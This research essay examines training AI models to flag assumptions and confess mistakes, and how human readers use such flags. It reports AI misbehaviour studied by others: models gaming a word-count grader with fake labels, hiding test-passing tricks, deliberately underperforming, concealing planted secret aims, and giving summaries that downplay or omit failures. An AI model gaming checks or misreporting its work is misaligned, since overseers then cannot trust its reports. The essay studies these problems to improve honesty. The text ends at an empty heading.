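Scoring rules can have the same effect when the grader does know the answer. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than "I don't know". Deducting a point for wrong answers, as Marcoccia's payment rule did, would discourage such guesses. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) refers to earlier work by the company which found that some datasets reward a confident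 guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty.

Flagging can also lose the model a reward. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a programming task so hard that a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training therefore favours the trick. It also favours not mentioning the trick, because a grader who read about it in the model's answer could withhold the reward.

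### Rewarding a separate report

OpenAI's *confessions* separate the reward for a good answer from the reward for an honest account of it. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A new message asks the model for a report on that answer. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and lists any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
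3. A second grader scores only the report, for how complete the list is, how accurate the assessments are and how well it covers the uncertainties.
4. Training applies the second score only to the report, so an admission can't reduce the reward for the answer.

The second grader doesn't have to know whether the answer was right. Barak and colleagues argue that the model should still score higher by being honest, because a true admission is easier to support than a false denial. In the programming example, if a denial would fool the second grader half the time, the model does better by admitting the trick as long as the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time. That seems likely, because the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick.

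OpenAI tested this argument with a grader that was bad at counting words. One prompt asked for a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the grader increasingly missed the failures. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly every failure.

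The main experiments tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking in situations that differed from its confession training and were designed to provoke behaviour such as ignoring instructions, cheating or inventing facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of failures it left unconfessed depends on how often it failed. That share would be about 9% if the model failed in half of the cases, but 44% if it failed in a tenth of them.

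False confessions seem to have been less of a problem. In a follow-up with a newer training run, Barak and colleagues found that when the model hadn't misbehaved, its report usually contained a denial of the misbehaviour or no mention of it. This was true both before and after the training.

When the model had misbehaved, training made a clear admission more likely. The largest change was that fewer reports expressed uncertainty about whether the misbehaviour had happened. But clear admissions became rarer on one test of whether models deliberately underperform. In most of these cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a high score.

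These results are weaker evidence about honesty than they may appear. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from honest confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. If models rarely tried to conceal anything in their confessions before training, there was little dishonesty for training to remove, and the improvement may have come from more thorough confessions. Thoroughness is valuable, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a model with a strong incentive to lie in its confession.

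Honest confusion is the central problem with flagging unwarranted assumptions. A confession about the lease memo might list "give the correct notice period" as an instruction and sincerely mark it as followed. The list of uncertainties is a better place for the flag, since it covers judgement calls as well as failures, but the model would have to recognise that it had made a judgement call. Barak and colleagues also note that a model might answer questions honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

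A confession may have one advantage over a separate reviewer, because the model writing it can draw on the internal activity that produced the answer, including activity that never appeared in its visible reasoning. Barak and colleagues haven't yet measured how much this helps. They could do so by comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's.

### Learning from admitted mistakes

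Even a small amount of training can make a model much more likely to disclose information it has. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) wrote 385 school-level factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. The model gave the wrong answer in half of them, but in every conversation it replied honestly when a user then asked whether the answer was true.

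The researchers also tested the model on much longer tasks in which its instructions contained a secret aim. In one, it had to book travel for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, however expensive, and tell nobody. The model denied having a hidden aim before the extra training, but admitted to it almost every time afterwards. The F1 score, which reflects both missed aims and false admissions, rose from 0 to 0.98. The model falsely claimed to have a hidden aim in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, up from none before the training.

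Surprisingly, practice in admitting factual errors carried over to such different material. But in every test the secret was written in the model's instructions, so the model had access to it. The experiment shows that training can overcome an instruction to conceal something, but not that a model can learn to find an assumption it never registered. The lease memo's model had no instruction that mentioned residential leases. The trained model also revealed the secret only when someone asked.

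Asking the model whether it was causing harm exposed fewer hidden aims than asking directly whether it had one, partly because some of the aims, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't obviously harmful. A reader who wants to know about a model's assumptions should therefore ask about them directly rather than ask whether the answer is safe or correct.

### Asking before answering

A model that is unsure about the lease could also ask before it writes the memo, but it is hard to ask about what matters without pestering the user. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that writes clarifying questions for a coding agent. They removed some details from descriptions of software faults and let a simulated user with the full description answer questions before the agent started work. The table shows the results on 250 tasks.

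| Who asked questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three tasks, so the important result is that it did as well while asking about 40% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the performance the agent had lost because details were missing.

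The reward for CLARITI had four equal parts. It favoured questions that the description hadn't already answered, that were specific to the fault, that the user could answer, and that concerned the kinds of detail most closely linked to success, with error messages ranked first. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of the tasks, barely more than without any questions. Unhelpful exchanges seem to have distracted the agent. On one task, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

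CLARITI still had trouble when noticing missing information required a deep understanding of the code. This resembles the adviser's problem with the lease. The simulated user also answered every question from a complete description, but real users may lack the patience or the information to do so.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to ask questions during tasks such as booking a restaurant. Part of the reward came from another model, which scored each question for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Another part was for correct formatting, with the reasoning and the question each marked. The trained model completed 46.2% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 25.6% before training and 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The format reward gives full marks only to outputs that contain a question, which could encourage needless questions, but the paper reports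 that conversations did not become longer.

Rewarding questions that look good can fail in the same way as rewarding answers that look good. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such a reward with one based on what the user's reply reveals. Let *G* be the user's true goal, *x* the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the reply. Their reward is

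log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*),

divided by the length of the goal. It is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable in the model's estimation, and zero if the model doesn't ask. During training, the simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, so that the model couldn't earn a reward by asking for "more information".

An agent completed 15.4% of tasks on average across two kinds of customer service without a question-asking model. It completed 17.8% with a model trained on Deng's reward and 13.2% with a model trained to ask questions that a judge rated highly. The differences are small, and one of the two sets contained only 50 tasks. Still, the model trained on the judge's ratings made the agent worse at airline tasks, which were absent from the training.

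### When to ask and when to proceed

A model can also go ahead and state its assumption in the output. Which is better depends on the cost of a question and on what happens if the assumption is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the assumption is wrong, *a* the time it takes the user to answer a question, *R* the time to repair the work if the user acts on the flag, and *c* the cost if she doesn't. If she acts on a share *f* of the flags that call for action, asking is better when

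*a* < *p* × [*f* × *R* + (1 − *f*) × *c*].

Suppose a question takes the adviser two minutes to answer. As before, a repair takes ten minutes and an escaped error takes up ten hours. If she acts on 80% of the flags that matter, a wrong assumption takes up 128 minutes on average, so the model should ask whenever an assumption has more than about a 1.6% chance of being wrong. Below that, a sentence in the memo is better.

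An agent that serves the notice itself should ask more readily. If it emails the landlord before the adviser reads its report, the flag comes too late to prevent the error, and asking is worthwhile when the chance that the assumption is wrong exceeds about 0.3%. The calculation assumes that the user knows the answer. When she doesn't, a question wastes her time, and the model should state its assumption or write a separate version for each kind of lease.

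### What released models disclose

Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports a large improvement in how often models disclose problems without being asked. In the test, a model receives the record of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody approved. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that the work looks great. The score is the share of summaries that do not disclose the problems.

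According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which cites the system card, this share was 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic chose sessions in which the model doing the work had misled the user, so the test is harder than a random sample would be. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Fable 5.

Unapproved design decisions are a kind of unwarranted assumption, so the test is relevant to the final reader. But the model only has to report signs of failure that are already in the record. It also summarises work that it didn't do, and the sessions are shorter than similar ones Anthropic has seen in real use. The result is therefore compatible with the much higher rate of unfaithful reports that Yang and colleagues found in real coding sessions, which also used earlier models.

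Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a newer but different measurement. An automatic classifier searched training sessions for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that both models attempted, it flagged 0.18% of sessions for Mythos 5.1 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases, so it would miss many subtle ones, and these percentages can't be compared with the 4.6%. The system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5.

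Other tests show that a disclosure can be too weak to help. Anthropic gave models a dataset and some faulty code for analysing it. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both noticed every fault but presented them differently. In one case, the code counted two people with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the average and told the user why. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and described them as the script's convention, though it mentioned that they lowered the result and offered to change them. A hurried reader could assume from the word "convention" that the zeros were deliberate.

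Models also disclose more when someone asks. In a test where Claude models came across leaked answers to a problem, they nearly always acknowledged this when asked afterward. Only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mentioned it without being told to. Even when explicitly told to report leaks, Mythos 5 didn't do so in about a quarter of the sessions where it had seen one. Instructions that described the use of leaked answers as cheating made all the models less likely to mention it, perhaps because disclosure then looks like an admission of guilt.

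### Rewarding the flag that matters

Few of these methods measure whether a model flags the assumption that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI checks whether a model confesses to particular kinds of misbehaviour, Li's team checks whether it admits to an aim the team planted, and Anthropic's summary test checks whether it reports failures already on record. CLARITI rewards questions that seek useful missing information, whether or not the agent would otherwise have guessed wrongly. A model could do well on all of these without flagging a wrong assumption.

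A more direct reward would require tasks with a known missing fact. A developer could take a file about a real lease, remove the type of lease, and ask for a memo. The model would write the memo and then a short list of flags. Only then would a grader consult the full file to see which assumptions were false and whether the list named them. The reward for the list could be

*h* × (false assumptions named) − *k* × (all flags),

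where *h* is the benefit of a correct flag and *k* the cost of reading one. A flag then pays only if the chance that the assumption is false exceeds *k*/*h*. With *h* at ten and *k* at one, the model would learn to flag an assumption when that chance is above 10%. Without the second term, it could earn the full reward by listing everything it could think of.

Training should apply this reward only to the flags, as OpenAI does with confessions. Otherwise, a model might get more reward by making a false assumption on purpose and then flagging it. The missing lease should be residential about as often as it is in advisers' actual work. If every lease in training were commercial, the model would learn to flag the lease type regardless of how likely its assumption was to be wrong.

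Another risk is vague flags, since "the facts of this case may differ" is never false. Deng's measure suggests a way to exclude them. A second model would look up in the full file only the facts a flag identifies, and the grader would measure how much this raised the probability of the correct notice period. A flag that names the lease type would raise it substantially, but a general disclaimer would not, because it gives the second model nothing specific to look up.

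Such training would take more work than confessions, which need no record of the truth and so can accompany any task. But for software, Vijayvargiya and colleagues have already built much of the material, including full task descriptions, shortened versions and tests that show whether the finished code works. A developer could let the agent proceed on its assumptions and check whether it had flagged the one that made the code fail. Developers would still choose which facts to remove, and a model might learn to flag only those, so they would have to test it on kinds of missing facts that never came up in training.

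## What do readers do with the flags?

A flag such as "This assumes that the lease is residential" prevents an error only if the adviser reads it, checks the lease and rewrites the memo. Even an accurate flag can fail to raise the catch rate, because the adviser may skip it or may respond by trusting the whole memo a little less without finding the error.

A flag marks a particular claim, while most chatbots display only a general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that users often accept wrong answers uncritically despite these disclaimers. They also cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about language models' limitations reduced excessive trust. But a disclaimer is the same on a correct memo and a faulty one, so it doesn't show the adviser where to look.

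A list of common error types gives readers more direction. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who assessed a model's answers about scholarly papers rarely noticed invented citation details. One noticed them by chance, after spotting mistakes in their own name. Once they had a list of error types to look for, five of the experts found such details, though looking a second time may also have helped.

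### Answers that express doubt

In an early experiment on doubt expressed in a model's own words, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested 404 people. When answers opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with the system less often and gave more accurate answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to people following fewer wrong answers, although participants still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Microsoft gives first-person doubt as an example of good practice in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire.

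Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People's confidence was less well calibrated than the models' and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. These results don't show whether people corrected any of the answers.

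Simple confidence labels seem to have little effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer. Some answers were wrong, such as one that gave the starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. People rated answers labeled high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those labeled low-confidence 3.62. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answer was right, so the labels couldn't have helped anyone find the errors. But the ratings differed by only 0.15 points, so even a well-placed low-confidence label may not prompt much checking.

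Labels can also mislead people about what the AI has done. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Explaining the system's uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions averaged 5.78 out of 7 whether they saw such an explanation or none.

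Readers may also heed a warning but be unable to work out the right answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people less likely to accept doubtful recommendations. The participants' decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

### Marks on particular claims

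More precise flags don't necessarily make people check more carefully. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Participants could follow links or search the web. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw highlights on individual words.

None of these displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4%). People who saw scores for each step searched the web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2% without scores, so the scores may have replaced some of their own checking.

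The marks themselves may have been poor. They came from GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, and Villavicencio and colleagues warn that such estimates are often overconfident. The word highlights were based on each word's probability, which can be low simply because the same point can be phrased in several ways.

A small experiment with a much better detector found a benefit. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions about fictional company documents with the help of AI answers, some with planted errors. GPT-5 highlighted sentences that the documents contradicted or didn't support. It marked all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones.

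| Display | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a short explanation | 86.9% |

Participants ranked the version with explanations most useful, although it was no more accurate than the version without them. They also opened the source documents less often with explanations, about nine times per 20 answers instead of 12, though this difference could be due to chance.

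In an extra round, the researchers reversed the marks on half the answers. Participants scored 78.6% on those and 90.0% on the rest. The two halves used different questions, so the reversed marks may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5 had also written the planted errors, which may have made them unusually easy for it to detect.

### Questions before the answer

A model can also flag a doubt by asking a question before it starts work. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect the way people check the answer. The study gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Each task had three parts, each combining a firm requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. For half of the participants, the assistant asked about two of these preferences before answering, and for the other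 half it answered immediately.

In one task, participants had to get a smart lock installed within a week, a deadline shown on the screen beside the assistant's answer. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. If they did, a faulty answer would recommend one they could install themselves but that took two weeks to arrive. Two of the three answers each participant received contained one planted error of this kind.

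| Measure | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Planted errors that participants named | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

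People who had answered questions felt better understood, read less carefully and accepted more faulty answers. They also named fewer errors, but this was the only difference that wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that questions lower the catch rate. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust wouldn't have revealed these differences.

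The error's location made a clearer difference. Among people who had answered questions, 23% named the error when it was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 37% did when it was elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant had settled the parts it asked about, or liked those parts more because they matched their preferences. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If a model asks the adviser about the type of lease, it will probably get that right, but she may then check the rest of the memo less carefully.

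At the end, the researchers revealed the errors and asked participants whether they had noticed them. People had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases where they reported noticing the error, 90% where they reported only suspecting a problem, and 92% where they reported noticing nothing. These reports rely on memory, but they suggest that vague suspicion rarely leads to a correction. A flag should therefore name the assumption.

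The experiment doesn't measure the main benefit of questions, preventing errors, because Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of errors in both groups. At the acceptance rates in the table, asking questions would reduce the number of faulty answers people accept if it prevented more than a quarter of all faulty answers (1 − 39/52).

### Refusals, nudges and cautious AI

People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The study had 599 people rate 18 responses each, a mixture of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. A brief explanation raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 when two of the 18 responses were refusals, but made no significant difference when four were. Training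 a model to maximise users' satisfaction therefore risks training it to guess.

Warnings during ordinary chatbot use may change what people say more than what they do. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people a browser extension that used a second model to review each ChatGPT or Claude response and flag problems such as overconfidence and possibly invented facts. The extension hid its flags for a week, then showed them for a week.

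Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users agreed that the extension had made them more aware of potential harms. But they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after only 10.8% of flagged responses, compared with 8.7% when the flags were hidden, and the difference was not significant. With the flags visible, users challenged or corrected the chatbot more often (6.2%, up from 2.4%) but asked for sources less often. The chat logs don't show whether people checked anything outside the conversation.

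Seeing an AI express caution can also affect how people judge their own knowledge. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another group saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

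When participants later worked without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated. Their calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated person, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. They had mostly learned to make less extreme estimates, and their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did. A cautious AI might therefore help readers realise how little they know, but the experiment gives no reason to think they would catch more errors.

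### False alarms

Readers can start to ignore flags if most of them are wrong. Hospitals have long had this problem with software that warns about risky prescriptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many overrides are correct, because the alert doesn't apply to the patient. But clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts may start to dismiss important ones too, which is known as *alert fatigue*.

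How often AI flags are false alarms depends heavily on what the AI is looking for. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers. Of the leading systems' flags about general issues, 3% were clearly false. Their flags about mathematics were false 30% of the time in astrophysics papers and 67% of the time in machine-learning papers.

False alarms also outnumber correct flags when errors are rare. *PremiseCheck* (2026) simulates a system that flags peer reviewers' comments for a person to check. Only 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error. The system's flags found errors two to three times as often as random choice would, so about 10% to 14% of the flags were correct.

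None of the experiments above varied the share of false alarms over weeks of ordinary work, so they can't show how quickly people would start to ignore a model's flags.

### Errors without a flag

Flags may also make the rest of a draft look safer than it is. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a similar problem that Pennycook and colleagues found with labels on false news, called the *implied truth effect*. Readers trusted unlabelled items more because they assumed these had passed a fact check.

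*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting uncertain claims, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the parts without highlights. This danger is greatest when a model is confidently wrong. Some methods estimate uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times, so a model that makes the same mistake each time will appear certain.

The evidence on AI flags is indirect and mixed. One user in Elangovan's study felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged." But Nahar and colleagues found that people rated a system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer than when it always answered. Refusing to answer is different from flagging part of a draft, though, and accuracy ratings don't show how carefully people check.

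Skitka's flight simulation is closer to the final reader's task. Students with an automated aid caught far fewer of the events it didn't announce than students without one, which suggests that people look less carefully for problems when they expect a machine to point them out. But none of the experiments on language models compared how many unflagged errors people caught in the same drafts with and without flags.

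### A worked example

Suppose a draft rests on 20 assumptions, one of them wrong. A model flags 70% of wrong assumptions and 10% of sound ones, for an average of 2.6 flags (0.7 + 19 × 0.1). Without flags, the reader catches 30% of wrong assumptions. With flags, she catches 90% of the wrong assumptions that are flagged but only 20% of those that aren't, because she now checks unflagged assumptions less carefully.

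Let *h* be the share of wrong assumptions that the model flags, *f* the share of flagged errors that the reader catches, and *u* the share of unflagged errors that she catches. Then

catch rate = *h* × *f* + (1 − *h*) × *u*.

This gives a catch rate of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, more than twice the rate without flags. Flags would lower the catch rate if the model flagged fewer than one in seven wrong assumptions, because readers would pay less attention to the unflagged ones and miss more additional errors there than the flags helped them catch.

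| Situation | Average flags per draft | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 30% |
| The example above | 2.6 | 69% |
| The reader catches only half of the flagged errors | 2.6 | 41% |
| The model flags only one wrong assumption in ten | 2 | 27% |
| The model flags everything, and the reader has time to check three flags | 20 | About 30% |

If the model flags all 20 assumptions, the flags don't help the reader choose which to check. She could check them all and catch 90% of the errors. If she has time for only three, she is unlikely to pick the one that is wrong, and her catch rate is about the same as without flags.

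The example favors the flags because every draft contains an error. If only one draft in ten did, the model would raise about 21 flags in ten drafts, and about one flag in 29 would be correct. Under the earlier assumptions, the flags would still be worth reading, because the adviser would spend about 41 minutes on them, at two minutes each, and the extra errors she caught would save 230 minutes on average. But after dozens of false alarms she might stop reading them. The flags would do more harm than good if she caught fewer than about a third of the errors they marked.

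A detection rate of 70% is plausible for some kinds of error. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), an AI detector at least partly marked 74.9% of the passages that people had identified as unsupported or false, and GPT-5 did better in the experiment by Kamei and colleagues. Unstated assumptions are probably harder to detect, because there may be no sentence to mark. The assumed drop from 30% to 20% for unflagged errors is proportionally similar to the drop in Skitka's simulation.

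### Should developers train models to flag?

Flags could help because readers often check the wrong things, as did most of those who missed defects in Dissanayake's programming experiment. When a flag names the right assumption, readers know what to check and can often confirm the error quickly. Accurate flags could therefore raise the catch rate a great deal, even if readers still miss most unflagged errors.

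Flags will miss a model's most confident mistakes, because it can't flag assumptions it doesn't treat as uncertain. This limits the benefit, but in the example flags still help as long as they cover more than one wrong assumption in seven. Developers would need to measure coverage separately for each kind of assumption, because a model could flag 70% of wrong assumptions overall but almost none of those about leases, which would leave the adviser worse off than if she had no flags.

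Readers may check only the flagged parts, but an employer can reduce this risk by having someone review some unflagged work as well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checking in the US food-aid programme, compares reviewing only flagged cases with combining flags and ordinary review. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate with flags alone and 27 with the combination. When it flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. The simulation assumes a level of reviewer performance, so it illustrates the principle but doesn't show how real reviewers would behave.

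Users' preferences are another obstacle, since people in Nahar's experiment preferred a wrong answer to none. A flag leaves the answer in place, though, so users may tolerate it better than a refusal. When users in the extension study rated a visible flag, they called it helpful about two thirds of the time. But they had volunteered to install the extension and received a bonus for rating flags, so other users may be less patient with them.

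The most serious objection is that flags shift blame to the user. Elangovan and colleagues say one advantage of tools like theirs is that they spread responsibility for AI safety beyond developers, including to users. But suppose the adviser overlooks a flag about the lease type among dozens of false alarms. The developer and her employer can both point out that she had a warning. If any flag gives them this defence, they have an incentive to flag everything, even though that wouldn't help her.

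The adviser was already responsible for the memo, and a flag gives her a better chance of getting it right if it names a specific assumption, she has time to check it, and enough earlier flags have been correct to justify her attention. Developers could support this claim by publishing how many wrong assumptions their models flag and how many flags are false alarms. Employers would have to include time for checking flags in the reader's workload. Without these conditions, a flag is little better than a general disclaimer, and it would be unfair to blame the adviser for missing it.

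## Can organisations and laws rely on the final reader?

Laws, professional rules and contracts already make final readers responsible for errors in AI output. They usually require someone to check the output, or be able to check it, without specifying how many errors that person must catch.

### Who has to check

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rule. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also lists automation bias as something they must be able "to remain aware of".

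The rule does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A chatbot that drafts lease memos for a private adviser would probably not count as high-risk.

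Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. A developer could perhaps satisfy its clause on automation bias with warnings and training, even if overseers still missed most errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

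Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Panko's groups showed that readers tend to miss the same errors, which limits how much a second reader adds. Two readers who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 64% if they missed errors independently, but 52% if the second caught only 20% of the errors the first had missed.

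US lawyers have a more general duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented, and they stood by the decisions when the court questioned them. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), and fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for failing as gatekeepers (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases* database).

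Some courts now specify what to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can complete this check by opening each cited case, but it catches only some errors. The lease memo would pass, because the statute exists and the memo cites it accurately.

Clinics that use AI to draft replies to patients also depend on a final reader, the clinician who edits the draft or writes a new reply. AI companies give users a similar duty in their contracts. OpenAI's terms of use that took effect in December 2024 require users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. The adviser accepts this duty when she opens an account, even if she knows nothing about commercial leases.

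### What gets through in court filings and reports

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had found 2,334 cases with AI-invented material by 23 November 2026. The number per quarter fell during the year, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't regard invented citations as a major problem. Lawyers are unlikely to have stopped using AI, since 96% of law firms' summer associates in a survey that Hicks cites used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

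The decline may be smaller than it looks, because some cases enter the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 quarters from the latest total leaves 944 cases for earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 of them since then. The figures for recent quarters could grow in the same way.

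Charlotin's count, like the one by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, leaves out invented citations that people removed before filing, so it doesn't give a catch rate. It also leaves out those that no court addressed. Even if the 376 cases in the third quarter were all the filings that contained invented citations, the share of drafts corrected before filing would depend on how many drafts had contained them. It would be 62% for 1,000 drafts and 99% for 37,600.

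The count is a particularly poor measure of lawyers' checking, because most of the cases involve people representing themselves. But professionals make these mistakes too. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior prosecutor in England who cited a case that didn't exist. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer during an internet search, so lawyers may have to check AI output even when they didn't set out to use AI. Output from specialist tools needs checking too. UNC Law Library cites an article by Magesh and colleagues in which leading AI legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents.

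Even after someone objects, the correction can be superficial. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which lawyers admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Because the cases were real, a reader who checked only that they existed would have approved both versions.

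Errors in a report can get past both the large firm that writes it and the client that publishes it. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to partly refund the Australian government's employment department for a report written under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte and the department could both have looked up the references before publication, but a university researcher, Christopher Rudge, noticed the errors after the report was published. The corrected version disclosed that the team had used a tool built on GPT-4o. This single case doesn't show how often such errors get through.

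### AI drafts in live clinics

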